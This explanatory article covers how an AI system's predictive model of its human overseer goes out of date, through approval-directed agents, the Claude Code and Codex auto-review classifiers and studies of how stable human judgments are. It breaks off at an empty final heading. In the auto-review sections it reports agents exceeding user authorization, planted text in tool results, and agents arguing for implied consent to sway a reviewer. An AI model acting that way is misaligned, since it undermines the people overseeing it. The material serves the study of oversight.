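# Keeping an AI system's model of its human overseer up to date

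## Acting on a prediction of what the overseer would say

An overseer model is trained to predict how an AI system's overseer, the person whose yes or no should govern what the system does, would answer a request for approval. Instead of asking the overseer about every case, the system runs the case through the overseer model and goes ahead if the model predicts a yes. Developers train the model on answers the overseer has given in the past, so it describes the overseer as they were at the time. The overseer may since have changed their mind, moved into different circumstances or handed the job to somebody else.

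The arrangement has become important as AI agents have spread. These are programs built on a language model that carry out tasks by running commands, editing files, sending messages or spending money. An agent can need permission every few seconds, which is faster than a person can answer.

### Why systems stop asking

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a Manual mode in which users are prompted to approve most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that developers face dozens or hundreds of these security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work, and that users approve 97% of the prompts. Much of that figure would be explained by most of the commands being harmless, which they probably are. But the same users reject 39% of Claude's proposed plans, so they can be critical when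 they look. In a study with paid testers, most people approved a plainly dangerous command. Anthropic concludes that many users approve prompts by reflex.

People who tire of permission prompts also find ways around them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes users of OpenAI's coding agent Codex who switched to a mode with no enforced limits, or who wrote rules that allow every command beginning with the word "python". Prompts also hold up long tasks, since an agent that must wait for permission every few minutes cannot work overnight. Standing rules that allow harmless commands reduce the number of prompts, but *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) points out that a rule of the form "ask me about this" still leaves the user to decide on every action it covers.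 The same paper cites research on consent fatigue, which may make each additional prompt less effective as a safeguard.

If the system asked instead of acting on a prediction, it would rarely get a careful answer, because users are often tired of the questions or have turned them off.

### Approval-directed agents

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend), first described the idea in Arbital's *Approval directed agents*. He wanted an alternative to agents that pursue their own goals, because such an agent might pursue a badly specified goal against its users' wishes. His agent, Arthur, has an overseer named Hugh. For each available action a, Arthur estimates R(a), the rating between 0 and 1 that Hugh would give the action if he considered it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating, E[R(a)], which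 is the average of the possible ratings weighted by the probability Arthur assigns to each.

In most cases Hugh does not rate Arthur's actions; Arthur predicts how Hugh would rate them. One Hugh can therefore oversee many Arthurs, and the imagined Hugh can spend hours on a choice that the real one would have to make in seconds. However, Arthur acts only on what looks good to both of them, which limits how well it can perform. A chess-playing Arthur would pass over a winning move if Hugh could not see its merit even after long thought.

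How Hugh rates actions also matters, because Arthur is usually unsure what Hugh would say. In Christiano's example, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will hold. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and stopping has 0.01, so Arthur crosses. Hugh can prevent this by rating a wrong crossing very badly and taking off only a little for needless caution. Suppose a wrong crossing still earns 0 but a needless stop earns 0.995. Stopping then has an expected rating of 0.99 × 0.995 + 0.01 × 1, or about 0.995, which is higher than the 0.99 for crossing, so Arthur stops. A model that predicts only yes or no lacks this information about the stakes, so its designers have to supply it some other way, for instance by requiring more certainty before actions that could do serious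 harm.

Arthur could estimate what Hugh would say in several ways. With a good enough question-answering system, a designer could ask in plain language what Hugh would say after a few hours' thought. In a version closer to present machine learning, Arthur learns from examples. It keeps a joint probabilistic model of its observations and Hugh's approvals, takes the action with the highest predicted approval, and updates whenever Hugh chooses to enter a real rating, which he may do for any moment and any action. Christiano found this promising but would not have used it where the stakes were high. He also gave an example from his own programming. He had written a function that used a crude rule of thumb to choose between two methods for the next step of a calculation. He could instead have labeled some examples with his own choice and trained a small overseer model to predict what he would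 say and determine when to ask him for more labels.

Christiano saw that Arthur could be confident but wrong about what Hugh would say. He advised that in high-stakes settings Hugh should sometimes make Arthur consult the real Hugh even when Arthur knows the answer, so that Arthur will also ask when it only seems to know. He was less worried about Hugh himself changing. He expected an approval-directed system to help its overseer become wiser, and wrote that the overseer is not stable but "the overseer's values are." If Hugh's standards for approval also change, Arthur's examples will contain answers that Hugh would no longer give.

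Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an idealized learning agent that can let a mentor choose its action at any step. The mentor is a human or a policy already known to be safe. The agent keeps a probability distribution over possible models of the mentor and updates it only on steps where the mentor chose. The agent's probability of asking falls toward zero over time, which takes less of the mentor's time but leaves the agent few chances to learn that the mentor has changed.

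### Predicting one person's permissions

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, built such a predictor for one narrow kind of decision, whether an assistant may pass a piece of the user's data, such as a credit card number, to an outside tool. They gave 205 participants scenarios about health, finance, entertainment and other topics, and asked them to answer as if training a personal assistant. The predictor gives a language model the person's earlier decisions as examples, then combines its prediction with the decisions of people whose preferences seem similar.

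Wu and colleagues' prediction method reached 85.1% accuracy overall, and 94.4% when the researchers kept only its high-confidence predictions and left the other cases undecided. Accuracy was 66.9% with no history for a person, and a history of one to four queries improved it by 10.8%. The method depends on people being predictable, and in this study individual preferences tended to stay consistent within a context. The accuracy figures measure agreement with answers from the study, so they don't measure how well the same predictions would fit the same people a year later.

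### Automatic review in Claude Code and Codex

Replacing the user's approval with a model's judgment is now common practice. Claude Code's auto mode sends actions to a second model, the classifier, which Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) calls "a substitute for a human approver". Auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on August 14, 2026, as Hall (2026) reported that day in *PSA*. By late autumn, Anthropic had made it the starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan and provider, with exceptions such as organizations that use the configuration for US health-privacy rules. Users can still switch back to Manual.

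Most actions never reach the classifier. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes a fixed order of checks, in which the first match decides what happens. Permission rules written by the user or organization come first, and they can allow an action, forbid it or require Claude Code to ask the user. Next, Claude Code approves read-only actions and file edits inside the working directory, except in a few protected locations. Everything else, including most shell commands and web requests, goes to the classifier.

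The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls (the commands it proposes to run, excluding read-only lookups) and CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for a project. Claude Code removes the results of those tool calls, because a web page or file could contain text planted to influence the verdict. It also removes the agent's own prose, because an agent trying to finish its task can argue persuasively that the user has implicitly agreed to something. Anthropic wanted the verdict to rest on the action and the user's words.

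In the March 2026 design, the classifier works in two stages. A fast first pass outputs only yes or no and errs toward blocking. When it flags an action, a second pass examines the same input with step-by-step reasoning. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the first pass alone flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two passes together blocked 0.4% of them. The second pass also clears some actions that it should stop. Anthropic had collected 52 real cases in which an agent went beyond what its user had authorized, and the full pipeline let 17% of them through.

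The verdict comes from general rules and what the user has said. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, some rules block an action whatever the user wants. Others, such as the rule against force-pushing (overwriting the shared history of a code repository), don't apply if the action is a listed exception or the user has directly and specifically described it in a message. For example, "force-push this branch" authorizes a force-push, but "clean up the repo" does not. A boundary the user states in conversation is also a reason to block. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

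OpenAI's Auto-review for Codex follows a similar plan. Codex runs inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can act freely, and a separate agent reviews its requests to act outside it. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 would have interrupted the user under manual approval. The reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of the seven, which left three for the user to deal with. OpenAI reports that, across its deployment, sessions stop for a human about 200 times less often than they do with manual approval.

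Neither reviewer is an overseer model in the full sense, because neither learns to predict a particular person. The interpretive part of the Claude Code classifier's prompt is the same for every user, with slots where a user or company can list trusted systems, actions to block and exceptions. Two developers with identical settings who type identical messages should get the same verdict, even if one has refused such actions for years and the other has always approved them. A predictor like that of Wu and colleagues would distinguish between the two developers.

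This affects how each kind of system becomes outdated. A general rule needs revising when the company's policy or the technical setting changes, and its maintainer can update it for everyone at once. A model of a person can become wrong whenever that person's views change, which may go unrecorded. Both kinds of system still have to judge which actions a past permission covers. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but then treated a real sign of consent, sometimes an earlier approval of a similar action, as covering the current one. An overseer model trained on past answers makes the same kind of inference, from past approvals to a new action, every time it runs.

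### Mara's spending requests

Suppose the staff of a department head named Mara file 200 spending requests a day for equipment, travel, software and repairs. An assistant decides each request by predicting her answer. It learned from requests she decided herself, and its predictions match her real answers 95% of the time, so she would have decided about ten requests a day differently. Some of those are close calls that she might decide either way, and she accepts the rest because the assistant saves her time.

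Then a colleague commits fraud, and Mara starts requiring every price quote in writing, but nobody tells the assistant.

The assistant keeps approving requests that rest on a spoken quote. Its record contains many that Mara allowed, so it predicts with high confidence that she would approve the next one. If it asked Mara only about doubtful cases, it would send her none of these. She won't come across the problem in her ordinary work either, because approved requests are paid without anyone questioning them. Suppose ten of the 200 daily requests rest on a spoken quote. Overall agreement drops from 95% to roughly 90%, which nobody would notice without fresh answers from Mara, but on those ten requests the assistant goes from nearly always right to nearly always wrong.

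Before the fraud, the assistant's model of Mara was already wrong about ten requests a day, so it is unclear in what sense the model is now out of date. It is also unclear how often people's standards change like this. Some of the 200 requests will have to go to Mara for a real answer, and somebody must decide how many, how to choose them, and how much disagreement is enough to conclude that she has changed. A refusal on a bad afternoon should not change the policy the assistant follows, but the new rule about quotes should, preferably without affecting what the assistant has learned about travel and software. Mara may take on a larger budget and judge the same request differently, or she may leave and be replaced by someone who shares few of her habits. She may also tell the assistant to stop approving equipment purchases altogether, while the model, based on years of her answers, still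 predicts that she would say yes.

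## What it means for the model to be out of date

Mara's new rule about quotes explains only about half of the assistant's current disagreements with her, so counting the disagreements can't show whether its model of her is out of date. To find out, someone has to compare how well the model fits her answers now with how well it fit her answers when it was new.

### A definition

Let P_t(answer | case) be the probability that the overseer gives a certain answer if someone asks about a case at time t. If Mara would approve a particular hotel booking nine times out of ten, P_t(yes | booking) is 0.9. Suppose developers train a model on her answers up to time 0, and let S be a set of cases, such as all requests that rest on a spoken quote. D_t(S) is the model's disagreement with her on S at time t: the probability that her answer differs from the model's prediction, averaged over the cases in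 S. Each case keeps the same weight in the average at both times. The model is stale on S at time t if

D_t(S) − D_0(S) > m,

where m is a margin that the developers state in advance.

Subtracting D_0 removes any disagreement that already existed at time 0. For example, a model that predicts yes for the hotel booking will be wrong one time in ten, but it was wrong just as often at time 0.

Whether the model is stale depends heavily on the choice of S. With a margin of 0.06, it is stale on requests with a spoken quote but not over all of Mara's requests, where disagreement has risen by only about 0.05. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, warn that in medicine, too, an average can hide a decline in accuracy for one group of patients.

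The margin is there because some changes don't matter. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) argues that a monitor should ignore changes that leave a model's performance about the same, since they give no reason to intervene. A change can even make the model more accurate. If the assistant has always wrongly approved standing desks and Mara starts approving them, the model is now right more often.

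*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar rule for deployed models in general. It calls a change harmful when the model's average error since deployment exceeds its original error by more than a set tolerance. Averaging over the whole period makes the rule slow to respond to a late change. Suppose the assistant disagrees with Mara 5% of the time for 100 days and 10% of the time from then on. With a tolerance of three percentage points, the average passes the limit of 8% only after another 150 days. D_t(S) rises as soon as Mara changes, although estimating it still requires enough recent answers. Unlike D_t(S), the average error also changes with the mix of cases.

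### Other sources of disagreement

The mix of requests can make a large difference to how often the model disagrees with Mara. Suppose 80% of requests are for equipment, where the model disagrees with her 2% of the time, and 20% are for travel, where it disagrees 17% of the time. Overall disagreement is 5%. In conference season, travel grows to 60% of requests and overall disagreement rises to 11%, even though Mara would answer every request as she did before. The table lists this case with the others that produce disagreement.

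| Source of disagreement | Example | Observation that would separate it |
|---|---|---|
| Stale model | Mara now refuses spoken quotes, which she used to allow | She refuses most of the old requests of this type that she once approved, and still refuses them a week later |
| Noise | Mara refuses a hotel booking on a bad afternoon | On other days she approves the same booking about as often as she used to |
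| New mix of familiar cases | Conference season brings more travel requests, which the model has always predicted less well | Agreement holds steady within travel and within equipment, and only the total falls |
| New kind of case | Staff who now work from home start asking for furniture | The new errors are on requests unlike any in the record, and agreement on familiar requests holds steady |
| Model wrong from the start | The model approves catering for internal meetings, which Mara has always refused | Old answers that the developers kept out of the training data show the same disagreement |

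Several of these can happen at once. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) gives a method for dividing a drop in performance among them. In one example, a model that predicts employment from census data is 70% accurate in West Virginia, where its training data came from, and 61% accurate in Maryland. Cai and colleagues train a second model to tell the two states' cases apart, and give the most weight to the cases it can't classify confidently, because those are common in both states. Comparing the states' error rates on these shared cases shows how much of the drop comes from a change in how a person's description relates to their employment. The rest comes from a larger share of cases that were already difficult, or from cases that the training data barely covered.

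For an overseer model, the comparison on shared cases corresponds to D_t(S) − D_0(S). We can't make this comparison for the furniture, because nobody knows what Mara would have said about it at time 0. The model needs her answers on furniture whether or not she has changed.

Noise is easiest to recognize when the same person answers the same question more than once. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of writing style in research papers, had two annotators label some items a second time without telling them the items were repeats. On 80 repeats, one annotator changed a label to "annoying" three times and away from it four times, as noise would. The other changed to "annoying" twice and never away from it, too few changes to interpret. Yet on papers from 2026, 5.6% of that second annotator's labels were "annoying" in one batch and 10.0% in another, labeled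 on a different day, a shift that a small set of repeats can miss.

In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues looked for both kinds of instability. Over several sessions, they asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, repeating six of the pairs throughout. They measured how often each person's answers to those six pairs changed. They also trained a separate model on each session's answers and measured how much each person's models agreed with each other. The two measures of instability usually rose and fell together. However, 55 of the 404 participants were relatively inconsistent on the repeated pairs while their models stayed relatively stable, which suggests noise around a steady standard. Another 49 showed the opposite pattern, so checking only the repeated pairs would have made them look steadier than they were.

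### Concept drift and covariate shift

Machine-learning researchers have standard terms for these changes but don't all use them the same way. Dolin and colleagues define covariate shift as a change in a model's inputs while the relationship between inputs and correct outputs stays the same, and concept drift as a change in that relationship while the inputs stay the same. By these definitions, conference season is covariate shift and Mara's rule about quotes is concept drift.

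*Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) and the review *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) both define concept drift as any change in the joint distribution of inputs and outputs, P(X, Y). By that definition, conference season is concept drift too. Webb and colleagues call a change in P(Y | X) class drift, or subconcept drift when it affects only some inputs, as Mara's rule does. Class drift is necessary for an overseer model to be stale, but not sufficient, as the standing desks show.

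*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) considers a different sense of drift. It studies systems that send some cases to a human expert, and it represents the expert's answers as a distribution that changes over time. The expert might be a radiologist who gets tired during a shift. The correct diagnosis for each image stays the same, so the drift consists of mistakes, and the system should send the radiologist fewer cases while it lasts. An overseer model has no correct answer separate from the overseer's, because its task is to predict the overseer.

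### New facts and new standards

Suppose Mara learns that a supplier has been billing for goods it never delivered, and starts refusing its invoices. If the model receives only the item, the price and the supplier's name, Mara now gives a different answer to the same description, and the model is stale on that supplier's invoices. Suppose instead that the model also receives a field for whether a supplier is known to cheat, and has learned from earlier cases that Mara refuses invoices from such suppliers. Then somebody only has to update the field. The model isn't stale, because Mara would still give the same answer to any fully described case.

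Whether a model is out of date therefore depends partly on what the description of a case includes. Cai and colleagues make the general point that factors missing from the data can change the relationship between inputs and outcomes, and that adding those factors as inputs may make it stable again.

Mara can also change her standard without learning anything about the hotels she is judging. If she lowers the most she will pay from $250 to $200 a night, more detail about the hotels would not help the model. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) treats this kind of moved threshold as a change in the concept itself. Mara's old answers are still good examples of how she judges after the discovery about the supplier, but after the new limit, her approvals of hotels between $200 and $250 are misleading.

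Mara's rule about quotes could be either. Perhaps she never wanted to pay on evidence that was easy to fake, and the fraud taught her that spoken quotes are easy to fake. Or perhaps she now demands more proof for everything, in which case she should also have become stricter about, say, missing receipts.

Health researchers have a similar problem when patients rate their own condition. Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021), in *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, give the example of someone who rates chronic back pain at 5 out of 10, then suffers the extreme pain of renal colic, and afterwards rates the same back pain at 3. The patient's idea of what 10 means has changed, although the back is no better. *Response shifting*, a synthesis of 14 qualitative studies that looked for such changes, reports that researchers inferred evidence of them in all 14.

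*Critical examination of current response shift methods* (Sébille, Lix and colleagues, 2021) describes ways to separate the change in standard from the change in condition. In a "then-test", patients rate their earlier condition again after treatment. The difference between this rating and their original one estimates the change in standard, and the difference between this rating and the one they give their present condition estimates the change in condition. The method assumes that patients remember their earlier condition accurately. In another method, people rate the same written description of a hypothetical patient at different times, so they don't need to remember their own past health.

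The written description works well for an overseer because old requests are already on file. Somebody could show Mara an old invoice from the dishonest supplier with the name removed. If she approves it as she did before, her recent refusals are probably due to what she learned about the supplier. If she refuses, her standard may have changed, unless she recognized the invoice. Asking for her reasons would help, since Keswani and colleagues found that even repeated choices over several sessions didn't reveal why people had changed.

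### Snap answers and considered answers

P_t could describe the answer Mara gives at a glance or the one she would give after an hour's thought, and a model can be out of date for one but not the other. Suppose she gets busier and starts approving every software renewal under $500 without reading it. A model of her quick answers that learned from her earlier, pickier ones is now out of date, but a model of her considered answers is still up to date if she would still cancel unused licenses after an hour's thought.

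Christiano's Arthur aims at the considered answer, but most records of approvals contain quick answers. Developers have to choose which kind to predict, then collect old and new answers under the same conditions. Otherwise they may mistake the difference between Mara's hurried and careful answers for a change over time.

Considered answers aren't necessarily more stable than quick ones. In the kidney study, people who took longer over the repeated pairs gave slightly less consistent answers, even after Keswani and colleagues accounted for how difficult each pair was for each person. Longer response times are only a rough sign of careful thought, but the result doesn't support the hope that a model aimed at considered answers can go without updating.

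### Hard cases

Mara refuses a request at ten o'clock and approves it at eleven. If she misread the price the first time, the refusal was a mistake, and a model of her considered answers should ignore it. If nothing explains the reversal, it is probably noise. But suppose a tense budget meeting leaves her refusing nearly everything for an hour. Webb and colleagues call such a short-lived change a blip, and distinguish it from an outlier, a single odd answer. Strictly speaking, the model is stale for that hour. In practice, developers can average P_t over a longer period, such as a week, so that the blip barely affects it, but a lasting change then also takes longer to show. If Mara orders the system to stop, the order must take effect at once, even if her mood is brief.

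The definition also assumes that the overseer has a standard at time 0, but she may not have one. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine industry practitioners grade the output of a language model that picked out the names of people, companies and other entities in tweets. The practitioners needed criteria to grade, but grading also changed their criteria, which the researchers called criteria drift. Some wanted to add criteria after seeing a new kind of bad output, and others reinterpreted the ones they had. Two participants at first failed any answer that included something other than a proper noun, but later wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns.

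*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found similar behavior and asked how much of it was genuine drift and how much was a reaction to the particular outputs people saw. Later work has mostly taken the behavior as given. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) builds a scoring tool on the idea that people should derive their criteria from examples, and *RubricCraft* (2026) cites the finding that some criteria exist only in relation to the outputs a person has seen.

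If Mara's criteria form while she labels the first 300 requests, her early answers are already out of date when training begins. A model that gives all 300 equal weight will be partly wrong from the start, but it isn't stale by the definition, because D_0 includes those errors. Developers can reduce these errors by recording the order of her answers and asking again about some of the early requests. Her new answers may still not reflect her current view. One of Shankar and colleagues' participants twice gave a bad grade only to be consistent with earlier grades. The participants also relaxed the rule about proper nouns to fit what the language model produced, and it is debatable whether an overseer model should follow a change that the AI system caused.

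Finally, suppose Mara stops all conference travel in January to save money and allows it again in April. A model from December is stale in February but fits her again in April without being updated. If developers retrain the model on her refusals in February, it is stale in April. Webb and colleagues call this kind of change recurring drift. They also distinguish the distance between the start and end of a change, which is zero here, from the length of the path between them. Comparing only Mara's December and April answers would miss the change.

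## How much people's judgments change over time

How often an AI system's model of its overseer needs checking depends on how much people's judgments change in a week or over several years. To measure this directly, researchers would have to ask people who approve an AI system's actions to judge old cases again at intervals. The closest substitutes are studies in psychology, medicine and sociology in which the same people answered the same questions more than once.

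### Two weeks of kidney decisions

The kidney study by Keswani and colleagues is the most detailed of these. In each session, participants chose between the patients in 60 hypothetical pairs. Each description listed eight features, including the patient's years on the waiting list, number of child dependents, past violent crimes and the years of life a transplant would add. The six repeated pairs appeared twice in every session, and the researchers shuffled the feature order and patient positions so that people would not recognize them. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions and 132 in all five. Sessions were about 45 hours apart on average, and people who finished all five took a little over eight days.

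For each repeated pair, the researchers identified the patient each person usually chose and counted how often that person chose the other one. The average ranged from 6% to 20%, depending on the pair. People changed their answers much more often on the hardest pairs, where four features favored each patient, than on the easiest, where seven favored one patient and one favored the other. People who took more features into account were also less consistent.

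The researchers also compared the predictions of each person's session-by-session models on 10,000 random pairs. Models from sessions further apart agreed less, but the relationship was weak, with a Spearman correlation of −0.12 (0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one). Each model learned from only 60 answers, so noise makes any two of them disagree, but there is no obvious reason for noise alone to make them disagree more when the sessions are a week apart than when they are two days apart. The decline therefore suggests that some people's standards did change a little.

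### Four patterns of instability

Keswani and colleagues split the participants at the median on each of the two measures, which gave four groups. "Steadier" therefore means only steadier than the median participant.

| Answers to repeated pairs | Models from different sessions | People | Behavior across sessions | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steadier | Steadier | 147 | Relied on few features, and on fewer as the sessions went on | A settled view that became simpler with practice, or fatigue |
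| Steadier | Less steady | 49 | Started with more features and gradually dropped some | A real change in how they decided, or fatigue |
| Less steady | Steadier | 55 | Kept weighing many features in much the same way | Noise around a steady but complicated standard |
| Less steady | Less steady | 153 | Weighed many features and kept changing their relative importance | A standard that had not yet formed, or very noisy answers |

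People who drop features may have learned what matters to them by making decisions, in which case their later answers are the better guide. Or they may have tired and started looking only at the one or two features they cared about most, in which case their earlier answers are better.

The largest group is the hardest to interpret, because someone who answers partly at random will produce a different model in each session without having changed. The 153 people in this group also answered faster than the 55 whose models were steadier, which suggests less thought. The study reports that the larger group's weights shifted more and more across sessions, but it measured the shift as a running total, which can't go down, so the increase is weak evidence that their standards were moving in any direction.

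Interviews can reveal changes in judgment that look like noise in a record of choices. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) is an interview study by some of the same researchers. When the interviewer asked for their reasons, two participants changed their minds about whether a patient's dependents should count. During a comparison, a third began treating the patient's expected working hours as a sign of quality of life after the transplant. Four others wanted more information and said it might change their answer. However, people don't always describe their own standards accurately. In the larger study, participants with steadier answers tended to report that more features mattered to them than their choices reflected.

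### What instability does to predictions

Keswani and colleagues also trained models to predict each person's choices. With one common method, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 least steady participants than for the 147 steadiest. The gap was only five points for a language model trained on everyone's answers together, but that model made more errors in every group.

The researchers trained models on a single session and tested them on later ones to see whether predictions got worse as the models aged. For the least steady group, errors increased with the number of questions since training when the model had learned from the first, third or fourth session. For the second session, the trend fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). The increases were small. For models trained on the first session, each doubling of the number of questions since training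 added less than one percentage point of error. Over two weeks, errors depended much more on the person whose answers were being predicted than on the model's age.

The participants were members of the public who decided imaginary cases for $12 an hour. Mara spends real money and has made similar decisions for years, so she may be more consistent than they were. But most of them experienced nothing in those two weeks comparable to discovering a fraud or taking on a larger budget. The study is therefore more useful for estimating noise than for estimating how often an overseer's judgment changes in a lasting way.

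### Moral dilemmas a week apart

Other studies of moral judgment over short periods found similar instability. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked a smaller group of people about kidney patients in ten sessions over two weeks. On controversial cases, participants changed their answers 10% to 18% of the time on average. The spread between participants was 14 to 15 percentage points, about as large as the average, so some hardly ever changed their answers and others changed them often.

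Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave 288 people six dilemmas in which somebody could sacrifice one person to save five. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the sacrifice should be made, then rated the same dilemmas again six to eight days later, with the characters' names changed. In 14% of cases, the second rating was on the opposite side of the midpoint, and these reversals covered more than half the scale on average. Another 11% of ratings moved onto or off the midpoint. Slightly more than half of the participants reversed at least one judgment, but most of those reversed only one.

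Most of the instability looks like noise rather than real changes of mind, most of which should have lasted. In a third round a week later, people who had reversed a judgment in the first week had about five times the odds of reversing again in the second. About 16% of participants said that thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them had changed their mind, and those people accounted for less than a fifth of the reversals.

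An earlier study, *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?* (2017), reached a more optimistic conclusion from very similar data. Helzer and colleagues gave 122 adults similar dilemmas in two sessions at least eight days apart. People's average answers in the two sessions had a correlation of 0.66, the same as Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found for their ratings, and Helzer and colleagues took this as a sign of strong consistency. The two results are compatible because a correlation shows whether the people most willing to sacrifice one person in the first session were still the most willing in the second. It would be unaffected if everyone became stricter by the same amount. An overseer model has to predict one person's answer to a particular case, so the rate of reversals is more relevant to it than the correlation.

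### Self-consistency and the limit on prediction

A model can't always match a person's judgments if those judgments change over time. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) compared the accuracy of AI simulations of real people with those people's own consistency. The simulations used interviews with the person, the person's survey answers, or only demographic facts. The participants also answered the same questions again two weeks later. The table shows how often each method matched their original answers on questions shared with the 2022 General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults.

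| Method | Match with the person's original answers |
|---|---|
| The person, two weeks later | 78.8% |
| Simulation from survey and interview | 71.8% |
| Simulation from interview only | 68.2% |
| Simulation from demographic facts | 58.6% |
| The most common answer in the 2022 survey | 56.3% |

The best simulation matched people about 91% as often as they matched themselves. It could improve by more than the remaining gap of seven percentage points, because a model can predict a person's answers more accurately than the person repeats them. For example, Mara approves the hotel booking nine times out of ten. If somebody asks her twice and her answers are independent, they agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, but a model that always predicts yes is right 90% of the time. Mara agrees with herself less often because either of her two answers may be the unusual one, while the model's prediction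 stays the same.

If a person gives their usual answer to a yes-or-no question with probability p, they agree with themselves with probability p² + (1 − p)², but a perfect model of them is right with probability p. With a self-consistency of 78.8% on yes-or-no questions, a perfect model could therefore be right at most about 88% of the time, when every question is equally noisy. That falls to 78.8% if people answer some questions completely at random and the rest with perfect consistency. The same reasoning applies to survey questions with more than two options, though the calculation is more complicated. The figures from the kidney study need no conversion, because they count departures from a person's usual choice. On the six repeated pairs, the best fixed prediction would be right about 80% to 94% of the time.

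Mara's assistant matched her answers 95% of the time before the fraud. If she gives her usual answer to each request 95% of the time, more training would not have helped, and she would have matched her own earlier answers only about 90% of the time. If she is more consistent, some of the ten daily disagreements were errors that the developers could have corrected. The developers can measure her consistency by giving her some old requests a second time. They also need this measurement to work out how many fresh answers it takes to detect a change, since inconsistent answers make a change harder to see.

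People in the simulation study gave a different answer 21% of the time, but most of these changes canceled out, so the overall distribution of answers hardly moved. Changing only about 2% of the answers to a typical question would have turned the first distribution into the second. Similarly, Mara could approve 80% of requests this month and 80% next month while reversing many of her decisions, so a steady approval rate is poor evidence that her judgments are steady.

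### Opinions over several years

In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, the sociologists Kiley and Vaisey (2020) analyzed 183 questions about attitudes and behavior from the General Social Survey, which interviewed groups of adults three times each over four years between 2006 and 2014. They compared two accounts of how people answer. Under active updating, a person starts from their previous answer, and any change becomes the new starting point. Under settled dispositions, a person's answers vary temporarily around a fixed tendency.

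The accounts make different predictions about the third answer, y₃, given the first two, y₁ and y₂. Kiley and Vaisey combined them in one equation:

E(y₃) = α + β[φy₂ + (1 − φ)y₁]

Here α is a constant and β measures how well the earlier answers predict the third. The weight φ measures how much more useful the recent answer is than the older one. If people have settled dispositions, φ is 0.5, because an answer from four years ago predicts the third as well as one from two years ago. If people update their views, φ moves toward 1.

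For most questions φ was between 0.5 and 0.6, and for 75 of the 183 there was no evidence of updating. One question asked whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all of these changes were temporary, about half of the 257, or 129 people, should have given the new answer again in the third interview, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey count the extra 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, as evidence of lasting change. The true number is probably about twice that, because 129 is the number expected if nobody changed for good. If 37 people, still only 1.6% of the sample, made a lasting change and half of the other 220 kept their new answer by chance, the total comes to 147.

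Kiley and Vaisey found that lasting change was below 1% for most questions and never above 5%. This is reassuring about any single question, but an overseer model covers many kinds of cases. At a rate of 1% per question, a person who answered all 183 would make about two lasting changes between one interview and the next. The method also misses some changes, because it can't detect a shift that moves everyone in the same direction and because errors in recording answers make φ look closer to 0.5.

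The exceptions suggest when an overseer is most likely to change. Confidence in the leaders of the executive branch had the highest φ of any question. It was 0.95 in the group interviewed from 2008 to 2012, when a new president took office between the first two interviews, and 0.57 in the group interviewed from 2010 to 2014, under one president. For the first group, the same question came to refer to a different administration, much as "our usual supplier" might refer to a different company after a contract changes. Answers to all six questions about gay rights also showed updating, while leading politicians were publicly changing their positions. Changes in party membership or churchgoing were more lasting than changes in private attitudes, perhaps because other people help to maintain them. A rule that Mara has announced to her staff may last longer for the same reason.

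Age mattered for only 22 questions. People aged 30 or under made more of the lasting changes on 14 of these, and older people did on the other eight. Hannikainen, Machery and Cushman (2018), in *Is utilitarian sacrifice becoming more morally permissible?*, also found that judgments differed more between generations than within one generation over time. When they asked a panel to judge several moral dilemmas again after eight years, there was no overall change, although individual changes could have canceled out. A more recent sample of the same age was more willing to sacrifice one person to save others. A younger successor might therefore differ from Mara more than Mara differs from her younger self.

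Some sociologists dispute that adults rarely change. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) argues that this conclusion comes from panels that ran for only a few years, and that it conflicts with longer panels, which show attitudes changing after major life transitions. Four years may be too short to include many of these events. For an overseer, comparable events might be a promotion or a serious loss, and a model could fit well for years before one of them made it outdated.

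### Patients' wishes about treatment

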